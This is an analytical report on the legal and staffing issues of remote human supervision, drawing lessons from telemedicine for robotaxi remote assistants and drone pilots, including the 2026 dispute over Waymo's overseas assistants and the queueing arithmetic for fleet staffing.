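A doctor on video owes the same standard of care as one in a clinic but cannot do the same examination. Suppose a woman tells a doctor by video that she has had a pain low on the right side of her abdomen since yesterday. In a clinic, the doctor would press on the abdomen to look for signs of appendicitis. By video, the doctor can ask her to press on it herself, but this is a poor substitute. To meet the standard, the doctor must recognise that the decision depends on a hands-on examination and send her to someone who can do one that day. Diagnosing a stomach bug and suggesting rest instead would be a mistake, and the limits of video would not excuse it.

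Telemedicine relies heavily on the duty to refer or decline, and whether that duty applies depends on the patient's problem. A doctor can usually renew a long-standing prescription for blood pressure tablets remotely if the patient has recent readings, but a new lump needs to be examined in person.

Remote care is held to the same standard as in-person care, but a court asks what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances, including the lack of alternatives. Without that flexibility, the standard could reasonably be called too strict for people who live far from a hospital. If the nearest clinic is four hours away and the roads are icy, telling the patient to go there may amount to giving no care at all. Similarly, seeing a stroke neurologist by video within ten minutes may be much better than seeing one in person after three hours. The doctor should still explain what the video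 can't show and what would make the journey urgent.

The duty to decline would also suit people who supervise machines. When a robotaxi sent a query about whether a school bus had active signals, the remote assistant in Michigan had to judge from what the car could send. An assistant who cannot tell should be free to say so and leave the car where it is, even though this causes a delay. Whether assistants do this in practice depends on how the software handles a "don't know" answer and whether the employer counts it against them.

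### Asking a colleague

Doctors often ask each other for advice informally. The adviser doesn't meet the patient or read the notes, and usually isn't paid. In *Reynolds v. Decatur Memorial Hospital* (1996), a neurosurgeon had discussed an injured child with the child's paediatrician by telephone. An Illinois appeal court held that the call had not created a doctor-patient relationship between the neurosurgeon and the child. The paediatrician remained in charge and was free to reject the suggestion. The court also worried that specialists would stop answering such calls if each one could lead to a lawsuit, which would harm patients.

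The Minnesota Supreme Court reached the opposite result on different facts in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). A nurse practitioner saw a woman with abdominal pain, fever and a high white blood cell count, and thought she needed to be in hospital. The nurse phoned the local hospital and was put through to one of its doctors, Richard Dinter. By the nurse's account, he told her the patient did not need admission. The woman went home and died three days later of sepsis from an untreated infection. The lower courts dismissed the claim against Dinter because he had no doctor-patient relationship with her. The Supreme Court revived it, holding that a duty of care did not require such a relationship if he could reasonably foresee that the patient would rely on his decision and be harmed if he made it carelessly.

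The decision alarmed many doctors, and two of the judges dissented. The majority distinguished the call from a chat between colleagues because Dinter was on duty to decide who got a hospital bed. The nurse was free to disagree with his medical reasoning, but she could not ignore his answer and admit the patient herself.

This is a better guide to remote assistance than the label "advice". Waymo argues that its driving system may reject an assistant's answer, which would make the assistant's position similar to the Illinois neurosurgeon's. If the car waits for the answer and moves off as soon as it arrives, the assistant's position seems closer to Dinter's. To decide which comparison fits, courts would need to know how often the software actually rejects answers, and in what situations. They might also hesitate to apply either case, because both concern advice to a trained professional who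 had seen the patient.

### Watching an intensive care unit

Remote intensive care is the part of medicine that most resembles a drone company's control room. Specialist doctors and nurses in a central office watch patients in several hospitals through cameras, monitors and electronic records, and software alerts them when a patient seems to be getting worse. They can speak to the staff in the room and order treatment, but somebody at the bedside has to do anything physical, such as putting in a breathing tube.

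A remote doctor usually needs a licence in the hospital's state and permission from the hospital to treat its patients. Checking every remote doctor would be a heavy burden for a small hospital that uses dozens of them. Since 2011, federal Medicare rules have let the hospital rely on checks done by the hospital or company that supplies the doctors, under a written agreement. The hospital receiving the service must send the supplier information about the doctors' performance, including complaints and harmful events.

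The hospital's own doctors may decide how much the remote team can do. *Association of Telemedicine for Remote Monitoring of Intensive Care Patients With Mortality, Complications, and Length of Stay* (Thomas and colleagues, 2009) studied six American intensive care units before and after they added remote monitoring. Local doctors gave the remote team full authority to treat only 31% of patients. For the rest, it could intervene only when the patient's life was in danger. The study found no clear reduction in deaths. The remote team's limited authority may be part of the reason, but the study can't show this.

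That division of authority is legally awkward. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drifts down between two and four in the morning, while the local doctor who limited the remote team's authority is asleep at home. The remote doctor notices but gives no order, because the drop does not yet seem life-threatening. The bedside nurse knows that a specialist is watching and assumes that silence means approval. By the time either of them acts, the patient has suffered kidney damage, and each can plausibly blame the other.

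Courts have published very few decisions about remote intensive care, so lawyers must argue from older cases. The most useful may be *Lownsbury v. VanBuren* (2002), in which the Ohio Supreme Court considered an obstetrician who had agreed to supervise trainee doctors at a teaching hospital but had never dealt with the patient. The court held that agreeing to supervise could itself create a doctor-patient relationship. On this reasoning, a remote doctor who has contracted to watch forty beds owes a duty of care to all forty patients, including any whose records the doctor never opened.

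*Lownsbury* also helps explain why a monitor who never presses stop might owe a duty of care, even though the English rule in *Tindall* might excuse them for merely failing to help. A remote intensive care doctor has done more than watch, because the hospital has arranged its night staffing around a promise that someone will respond. The same could be true of a drone supervisor whose employer has told the regulator that a human will intervene. The comparison is imperfect because a patient has a relationship with the hospital, while a passer-by has none with the drone company.

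A court may find both the remote doctor and the nurse negligent and divide the damages between them, or find only one negligent. Hospitals can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing who responds to which alarm, how quickly, and when the remote team must wake the local doctor. The agreement would not bind the patient, but it would be good evidence of what each person was supposed to do.

### What malpractice claims can and can't show

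Malpractice claims have not yet shown whether remote care is more or less dangerous than care in person. In *Reported Cases of Medical Malpractice in Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, Fogel and Kvedar (2019) searched legal databases for malpractice cases against services that sell remote consultations directly to patients and found none.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Legal databases mostly contain cases that produced a written decision, and most malpractice claims settle or fail before reaching one. Many of these services treat minor conditions such as acne, where a mistake rarely causes enough harm to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Claims also take years to reach court, and a service's terms may require private arbitration.

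Insurers see claims that never reach a judge. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals and runs a national claims database, identified about a hundred claims involving telemedicine from 2014 to 2018. Roughly two-thirds alleged a mistake in diagnosis, a higher share than among malpractice claims generally. A video link may well make diagnosis harder, but the higher share doesn't prove it, because telemedicine leaves out much of what doctors get sued for in person, such as surgery. If 40 of 100 in-person claims concerned diagnosis, 35 surgery and 25 something else, removing the surgery claims would raise the share concerning diagnosis from 40% to 62% (40 of 65), with no change in how well doctors diagnose.

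The claims also lack a denominator. A hundred claims would be a poor record for one million consultations and an excellent one for fifty million. Even a proper rate would need adjusting for how ill the patients were, since people with chest pain are more likely to go to hospital than to book a video call. Both sets of figures come from before the enormous growth of video consultations in 2020. They give regulators no good reason to relax the standard of care for telemedicine, or to tighten it. (States that relaxed their licensing rules during the pandemic provide a better test of licensing, though not of negligence.)

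### What other fields could borrow

Medicine was an established profession before telemedicine began, whereas driverless cars and drones had no existing profession of remote supervisors. Regulators could rely on the training and exams doctors already took, and courts could rely on the existing standard of care, because another neurologist can testify about what a competent neurologist would have done. An injured person who sues over a remote assistant's answer to a driverless car would struggle to find a comparable witness, since most people who know the job have worked for one of a few companies. The only written standard may be the defendant's own manual.

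A new licence for people who only give advice might also face a constitutional challenge in America. New Jersey's rule survived because states have long licensed doctors, but there is no such tradition for remote assistants. A state could answer that instructing a vehicle is closer to operating a machine than to speaking. That is probably the stronger argument, but *MacDonald* does not settle the point.

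Medicine's disciplinary arrangements would be easier to copy, and they address a weakness of employer certification, which is that a dismissed worker's record stays with the old employer. If an American hospital restricts a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, it must report this to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal register that also records malpractice payments and disciplinary action by state boards. Other hospitals must check the register before letting the doctor treat patients, and again every two years. The system has gaps; for example, a hospital can avoid reporting a restriction by limiting it to 29 days. But even a new occupation could have a register of this kind, because it needs only a reliable way to identify each worker and a legal duty on employers to report and to check.

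Compulsory records would also be useful for remote supervision. A doctor has to document a consultation, and under the EU directive the patient is entitled to a copy. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no comparable right to the log of what the remote assistant saw and answered, and may need a court order to get it. Insurance rules for doctors vary. The EU requires member states to have a system of cover or an equivalent guarantee. Only a minority of American states make doctors carry malpractice insurance, though hospitals commonly insist on it. For remote supervision, it would make more sense to insure the company than the individual assistant, because someone on an hourly wage could not afford cover for a serious crash.

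## Remote assistants in another country: the American dispute of 2026

American states usually require a doctor who treats patients by video to hold a licence from the patient's state. Few have a similar rule for people who advise driverless cars. In February 2026, Waymo told the Senate that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, and politicians from both parties objected. The dispute led to much new information about how American companies staff this work, and to several proposals to keep it in the United States.

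### The hearing and Waymo's reply

On 3 February the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent 14 questions to each of seven companies. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that distance slows the connection, that hostile groups could seize a control centre abroad, and that foreign staff may not be subject to American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. He wrote that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. He compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who plan and follow airline flights from the ground and need a federal certificate.

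The next day Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate Commerce Committee about the staff in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, as quoted in SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). On 16 February Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, asked the Transportation Department to investigate (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026).

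Two companies answered Markey on 17 February. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said all its assistants work in Texas and Pennsylvania. Waymo wrote that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in two Philippine cities. That is less than two minutes of staff time for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips, including time spent waiting for requests.

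Waymo's assistants in the Philippines must hold a driving licence valid there, have a clean driving record, speak English at an upper-intermediate level and pass drug tests. They also learn the traffic rules of the places where the cars run. Outside vendors oversee them, and Waymo also supervises them directly. Waymo's assistants in all locations retrain every six months. Any assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must complete further training to regain it. Only staff in the United States deal with crashes and other emergencies.

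Waymo rejected the comparison with flight dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight throughout, whereas its cars resolve most of their requests for help before an assistant replies and can override the reply.

### What the seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) on 31 March. Before he received any answers, Markey had called for assistants to be in the United States, so the report is a critic's case. But he also published the companies' letters, which let readers check most of his claims. His staff obtained some of the delay figures in later correspondence.

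| Company | Where its assistants work | Driving licence | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for three years | Not given |
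| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Philippine for the overseas half | 150 from US centres, 250 from the Philippines |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 at worst |

None of the seven companies disclosed how often assistants intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility warned that the companies' numbers would not be comparable. That warning is reasonable, because Waymo's requests include checks on whether a car is clean, and a total that mixed those with questions about school buses would mean little. Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changes the vehicle's driving plan, a more useful figure, but no company provided it. Without it, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a wrong answer occurs one time in a thousand or one time in a million.

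Waymo also declined to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. This was five weeks after the wrong answer about the Austin school bus and two weeks before the NTSB published its account of that incident.

Markey reported that Tesla's staff can remotely drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. This is correct, but he left out two limits in Tesla's letter. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and only after other measures have failed. Waymo has a weaker tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo says that nobody has used the tool outside training and that only its American emergency team could use it. The company doesn't count this as remote driving, though a person outside the car would decide when it moves.

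Markey also overstated one finding when he reported that all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Six companies did say some version of this in their letters. Tesla described limits on what its staff can command, such as the speed cap, but didn't say that the car would reject a bad instruction.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

Markey used the Austin incident to question the companies' assurances. He asked whether the assistant held an American licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. By then the NTSB had reported that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan. Markey's report doesn't mention this, the most important fact for any argument about overseas staff that relies on the incident.

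The incident is poor evidence about the effects of delay. The car had stopped before it sent its question, and the bus's stop arms were still out when it drove on. Waymo's median delays imply that a question and answer take about 0.2 seconds longer with the Philippines than with Michigan. That difference hardly matters when the car is stationary and the whole exchange takes several seconds. The NTSB's preliminary account does not identify the connection as a cause, but investigators have not said what image the assistant saw, so it may have been poor or outdated.

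Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote assistance. Markey cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but conceded that no study had found a dangerous level of delay for remote assistance. Under Germany's rule for remote drivers, if the picture and the command each took as long as Waymo's median one-way delay, a remote driver travelling at 50 km/h would have to slow to about 33 km/h when working from Michigan, and to 20 km/h from the Philippines. For assistants, the worst delays are more relevant than the typical ones, because a scene can change completely during a ten-second interruption. Markey asked for worst-case figures, but Waymo supplied only medians.

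The incident also does not show that foreign assistants know too little about American roads. Michigan, like Texas, requires drivers to stop for a loading school bus, and the assistant presumably held an American licence. The request was also about what the screen showed, namely whether the bus's signals were active. Someone who grew up with American school buses may well recognise the signals faster than someone who has only seen them in training, but one mistake in Michigan does not show how often assistants in the Philippines make mistakes. Waymo already scores its assistants on correctness, so it could settle this fairly easily by publishing error rates for the same type of request at each centre.

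The incident is much stronger evidence about bad advice. The car stopped correctly by itself, then broke the law because it accepted a wrong answer. Waymo had told Markey that its cars reject unsafe path suggestions, and five of the other six companies gave similar assurances. Motional gave the example of an object in the planned path. Such a check detects things the car might hit, and in Austin the way ahead may have been clear. Driving on was illegal because of the bus's signals, which were the subject of the car's query. The companies' assurances may therefore hold for collisions but not for traffic violations.

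Bringing every assistant to the United States would not fix that. Waymo could instead program its cars, once stopped for a possible school bus, to wait until the bus leaves or two assistants independently agree that its signals are off. This would delay traffic somewhat when the first assistant's answer was right.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The NTSB is also investigating a pass on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In September, the NTSB's page on the January incident was still preliminary and gave no probable cause.

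### Proposals to keep the work at home

When Markey published his report, he asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate the companies. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and connection delay, and would require companies to report on their operations. By early December there was no public sign that he had introduced it. His AV Safety Data Act, introduced six days before the hearing, is a separate bill about reporting mileage, injuries and unplanned stops.

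Another federal bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, goes further on location, but only for trucks. It would require remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). At least one trucking company has promised to keep its remote assistance operators in the country before any law requires it, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

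In June 2026 the California Assembly Transportation Committee was considering a version of Senate Bill 1246 that would have required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected to imposing the same requirements on two very different jobs. The legislature later dropped assistants from the rule. The final law requires only remote drivers to be in the country and hold a licence valid in California, according to the official digest reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2028.

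The law's opening findings still state that people "providing remote input" must be in the United States because of delay, but the rule itself lets Waymo keep using assistants in the Philippines. Judging by their letters, it would also change very little at the other six companies. Tesla is the only one of the seven that says it allows remote driving, and its staff are already in the United States with American licences.

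Washington, DC, is considering a different approach. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November draft that would let a city department limit remote operators' hours, set the number of vehicles per operator and require operators to hold a driving licence.

### What a domestic rule would add

Germany requires remote drivers and their control equipment to be in the country. The reasons for this are clearer than those for an American rule on assistants, because a German remote driver is legally the driver of the vehicle. The police can treat a remote driver much like any other driver, which would be difficult if the person were in Manila. An assistant has no such status in American law, so a domestic rule would need other benefits to justify it.

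One benefit of requiring assistants to be in the United States is a credential that the authorities recognise and can check. American employers and state regulators can look up an American driving record. Waymo says it continuously verifies its Philippine licences, but a Texas official who doubted this would have to rely on Waymo or ask the Philippine authorities. Still, a location requirement is an indirect way to get such a credential. A state could instead require an American licence, or a test on its own traffic law, wherever the assistant works. New Jersey does roughly this with doctors in other states.

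A stronger reason is that an American regulator can't simply walk into an office in the Philippines to check how many screens each person has or whether the night shift is fully staffed. It could make access a condition of the company's permit, as the FAA does when it certifies aircraft repair stations abroad, but visits would cost more and surprise visits would be harder to arrange. Waymo points out that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its remote assistance in 2025 and spent several days at one of its centres. The audit shows that outsiders can inspect the work, but Waymo didn't identify the centre, and TÜV SÜD audited the company against a standard written by an industry consortium.

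An assistant's location affects a lawsuit mostly by making evidence harder to get. Someone injured by a Waymo can sue the company in America wherever its assistant works, and the company is much better able to pay than the assistant. But the case may depend on what the assistant saw before answering. American courts can compel an assistant in Michigan to testify. To get testimony from a Philippine citizen living in the Philippines, the injured person's lawyers would usually need help from the Philippine courts, which can take months. The assistant may also work for a vendor that keeps some of the records. A state could help by requiring companies to store the video, the question and the answer in the United States. The assistant's testimony would be harder to replace, because the assistant might be the only person able to explain why "no" seemed the right answer.

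Markey's security argument is weaker in the form he gave it. He warned that attackers who took over a foreign centre might gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles, but Waymo's overseas staff have no tool for steering a car, and each account gives access only to the tasks its holder is certified for. Attackers could more realistically send wrong answers to many cars at once, and the Austin incident suggests that some cars would act on them. Attackers could do the same from a centre in Arizona, though American police could reach it sooner.

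Requiring remote assistants to work in the United States has drawbacks too. Two in the morning in Texas is mid-afternoon in the Philippines, so overseas staff can cover the American night while they are alert. Waymo doesn't make this argument, and defends its overseas centres mainly as a backup if another site fails. That defence is less persuasive because Zoox keeps several centres within the United States for the same purpose.

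There is a good case for requiring remote drivers to work in the United States, since delay affects their work directly and they may be held personally responsible for what the vehicle does. For remote assistants, a state would gain more from testing them on local traffic law, having the right to inspect any centre that advises cars on its roads, and requiring records to be kept where its courts can obtain them. A company that couldn't arrange inspections abroad would then have to move the work to the United States.

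## How many systems one person can supervise, and for how long

A company needs enough remote assistants, and they have to be alert, wherever they work. How many systems one person can handle depends on the job. An assistant who answers requests is limited mainly by how many cars need help at the same time, while a pilot who watches continuously is limited mainly by human attention.

### The arithmetic of answering requests

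The work that a fleet creates depends on the number of vehicles (N), how often each one asks for help per hour (λ) and how many hours of attention each request takes (s):

load = N × λ × s

The load is the average number of people who are busy at any moment. Suppose 1,000 cars each send 0.6 help requests an hour, and each request takes one minute to answer. These figures are invented, because the companies do not publish theirs. The fleet sends 600 requests an hour, which take 10 hours of work to answer, so the load is 10.

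Ten assistants would not be enough, because requests don't arrive at neat six-second intervals. A queue that forms in a busy minute would never reliably clear, since nobody has any time to spare. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, estimate staffing for driverless cars with formulas that telephone engineers developed for this problem. One of them, Erlang C, gives the share of requests that have to wait:

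share waiting = B ÷ (1 − (load ÷ staff) × (1 − B))

B is the share of requests that would find everyone busy if callers hung up instead of waiting. It equals 1 with no staff and is recalculated as each worker is added: B = load × previous B ÷ (staff + load × previous B).

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most answers are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), that any free assistant can take any request, and that every car waits its turn. The table applies the formula to the load of 10. The last column is a simpler estimate of how long the team would take to clear 200 extra requests that arrived at once, while the usual ten a minute kept coming.

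| Staff on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait for those that do | Time to clear 200 extra requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 68% | 60 seconds | 200 minutes |
| 12 | 45% | 30 seconds | 100 minutes |
| 15 | 10% | 12 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 20 | 0.4% | 6 seconds | 20 minutes |

With 15 staff, each person is idle for a third of the shift. The queue would be much longer without this idle time, though a manager might see it as waste.

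Certifying assistants for particular types of request, as California requires, can make the queue worse. If the company split its team in two, with each half certified for half the requests, it would need nine people in each, or 18 instead of 15, to keep the share of requests that wait at or below 10%. It would need more people because one team can be idle while the other is overwhelmed. Better answers about school buses may justify hiring three more people, but the added expense gives companies a reason to certify every assistant for every type of request.

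### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. They also sent what the company calls a "concentrated spike" of requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

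The city's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo's whole fleet was about 3,000 cars, so the count may include cars that stalled more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

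Erlang C does not apply to a day like this, because the requests had a common cause. One junction with its traffic lights out makes every car that reaches it more likely to request help. A car that stops to wait for an answer can then block the car behind, which may also need help. Stanford CIS has pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately. Requests therefore probably became more frequent and took longer to resolve. If cars request help five times as often and each answer takes twice as long, a load of 10 becomes 100.

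Even if Waymo had 70 assistants on duty that day, all dealing only with San Francisco, they would have needed about 21 minutes to handle 1,500 simultaneous requests of one minute each. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. A company can prevent at least that delay by keeping separate staff for the hotline, though they would have little to do on most days.

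Hampshire and colleagues anticipated the problem on a smaller scale, with the example of a fallen tree that stops several cars in succession. For the San Francisco area, under their assumptions about future traffic, their estimate rises from 39 remote drivers to 51 when the variance in simultaneous requests is four times as high. Those 12 extra drivers are a useful allowance for fallen trees, but probably far too few for a power cut. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) offers a better model for a power cut, in which requests arrive in large batches. Each batch lengthens the queue suddenly, and the staff then clear it slowly.

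The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This distinction is not entirely convincing, because the software determined when the cars requested help. Waymo's main remedy was to change the software, and it is giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has also introduced a way of prioritising problems, though it would not tell the hearing when it would have more capacity to respond. *FleetAgent* (2026) describes a research tool with a similar purpose, which identifies the vehicles in a fleet most likely to need an operator's attention.

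Reducing the number of questions is much cheaper than hiring hundreds of people for a rare emergency. But Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution, so it should be able to show that the cars make the right decision without them.

The formula also uses the same average time per request, however long the assistant's queue is. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested how simultaneous requests affect one person. Its 23 participants guided simulated cars through roadworks, with one to four cars needing help at the same moment and two minutes to deal with them all. Participants used three methods: choosing from paths that the software suggested, placing points on the road, or drawing the whole path with a mouse.

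More requests led to more missed cars and longer waits. Participants' ratings of their own task load rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. The method made almost as much difference, with ratings averaging 6.1 for choosing a path and 9.7 for drawing one. The participants were mostly of student age and had no experience of remote control, so professionals would probably cope with more requests, but the simulation left out connection delay, which would make the task harder. The finding about the method is more useful to regulators because it suggests that two companies could give each assistant the same number of cars but create very different amounts of work.

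### Watching when nothing happens

The load formula also applies to a single person who supervises robots continuously and is busy all the time. According to *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the number of robots one person can handle depends on how long a robot can operate alone relative to how long a person must spend attending to it. Researchers call this number "fan-out". A drone that needs one minute of attention and then flies safely for nine takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person could in theory supervise ten. This assumes that no two drones need attention at the same time.

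It also assumes that the supervisor knows which drone needs attention. That requires situational awareness, which *FleetScape* (2026) divides into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot might see a helicopter on the map, realise that it is descending, and predict that it will cross a delivery route in two minutes. A pilot who only reaches the first level sees the helicopter but will not act in time.

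Attention also declines. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a simulated radar display for rare signals, and they became markedly worse at detecting them within the first half hour. Many later experiments have repeated this result, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, notes that some studies find no decline, and that performance can suffer when a task demands too little or too much. A drone pilot who talks to colleagues, checks the weather and tracks passing aircraft has more to do than Mackworth's volunteers, and may stay alert for longer.

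Reliable automation can also leave supervisors less prepared for the failures that do occur, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. People who rarely have to intervene become worse at predicting what the system will do. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that when the system fails, they may struggle to understand why and to choose the right response.

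### Ninety-six drones, or four

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Oregon State University and Wing, reports the most relevant experiment on delivery drones. Six of Wing's certified pilots each supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour trials. The first trial had about 30 drones in the air, and the second had an average of 76 and a maximum of 96. During each trial, one crewed aircraft approached, then two more, and finally the weather turned bad enough that the pilot was supposed to pause the service. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements, voice and other signals.

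Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in the pilots' workload between the two trials, and it generally stayed within the normal range. A standard computer model, which they had adapted for the experiment, had predicted overload in both trials. The pilots also answered most questions about the situation well. The researchers conclude that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

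The experiment is weak evidence that supervising more drones makes no difference to a pilot's workload. Only six people took part, and all of them did the busier trial second, when they had already practised. The researchers had also chosen conditions that they expected to have little effect, as a baseline for a harder experiment. The results better support the conclusion that a pilot's workload need not rise in proportion to the number of drones when the drones fly themselves reliably.

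The weather is the more worrying part of the experiment. It was the one event that required the pilots to pause the service, and they knew roughly when the update would come. A few had still not paused it when the researchers questioned them minutes later, probably because they had not noticed the change. A pilot can have a comfortable workload and still miss the thing that matters. (The weather appeared as plain text in a corner of the screen, so an audible alert might have solved the problem.)

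Other studies give much lower numbers, or at least more signs of strain. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulated wildfire in which certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft. They succeeded, but performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two appeared at once from distant places. They also had to follow and reply to each radio instruction from the person coordinating the aircraft. *GURU* (2026) reports that in field studies for DARPA, the American defence research agency, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

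In earlier NASA research, people who looked at mock-up screens for ten aircraft worried that so much information would harm their attention. The researchers thought that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task. One of them, Michael Politowicz, told Aerospace America that the limit depends on what the operator is asked to do. A NASA-sponsored working group also heard evidence in 2025 that, in the operations it considered, the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did, according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*.

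These experiments are compatible, because a person may be able to watch 96 drones that avoid obstacles by themselves but struggle with four that need spoken instructions. Evidence from one operation is therefore a poor basis for setting a limit on another. None of the trials described here tested a full night shift, when a lapse in attention seems most likely.

### Taking over at a distance

Studies of drivers inside partly automated cars give some idea of how long it takes to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review lists the urgency of the situation and whether the driver was doing something else among the factors that differed between studies. At 50 km/h, a car covers 38 metres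 in 2.72 seconds and 275 metres in 19.79 seconds.

These drivers were already in the car and could feel it move. A remote supervisor may have been looking at a different vehicle, and must also wait for the video to arrive and the command to travel back. This delay affects situational awareness as well as steering. If the video is half a second old, a pedestrian at the edge of the screen may already be in the road, and the supervisor has to respond to where she probably is now.

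*Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation* (Maag, Gary and Neukum, 2025), a report for Germany's federal road research institute, says that a flat screen makes it harder to judge the surroundings and that long delays can make the scene seem less real. It suggests that this could lead some drivers to take the scene less seriously. The report recommends limits on driving time, compulsory breaks and checks on drivers' attention. But Maag, Gary and Neukum found hardly any research on who is fit to drive remotely, and relied largely on interviews with 19 experts and on the rules for other kinds of driving.

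The vehicle itself has to handle urgent situations, and nobody should rely on a remote person to prevent a collision that is seconds away. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research that limits safe remote takeover to speeds below 10 miles per hour or vehicles that have already pulled over.

### What a rule should limit

Suppose a fixed ratio requires one assistant for every 50 cars. At one company, each car needs a minute of help every five hours, so 50 cars create 10 minutes of work an hour and the assistant is mostly idle. At another, each car needs a minute of help three times an hour, so 50 cars create 150 minutes of work an hour, enough for two and a half assistants.

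Each person can also supervise more cars in a larger fleet. In the example of 1,000 cars, 15 staff, or one per 67 cars, kept the share of requests that had to wait to 10%. A fleet of 10,000 identical cars would need about 115 staff, or one per 87 cars, for the same result, because random peaks partly cancel out in a larger group. A larger fleet does not have this advantage in a power cut, because more cars in the same city would need help at once.

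It would be better to regulate how long vehicles wait. A regulator could require a company to answer nearly all urgent requests within, say, 30 seconds, and to report its results for the busiest hours as well as the average, because an afternoon of long waits barely changes a monthly average. The company would then choose between hiring more assistants, improving its software and running fewer cars. The regulator should also check a sample of answers for accuracy, since a speed target alone would give assistants a reason to answer "No" about a school bus before looking properly.

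Timing responses to requests works less well for people who watch for problems, because a problem they miss produces no request. The FAA's proposed rule for flight coordinators sets no fixed number of aircraft and instead bases the limit on what a person can safely manage in an emergency. That is the right aim, but the rule needs a way to test how much a person can manage. Companies could insert simulated problems into ordinary shifts and record how many the supervisor notices, and how quickly. Until a company has done such tests, a fixed maximum would still be sensible.

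The same tests could help set working hours. Research on attention supports regular breaks and changes of task, but it does not establish a maximum shift for a control room. Mackworth's half-hour figure for when performance fell comes from a monotonous laboratory task, so it would be a mistake to copy it into law. If supervisors at a particular company miss twice as many simulated problems in their sixth hour as in their first, the regulator has much better grounds for shortening their shifts.

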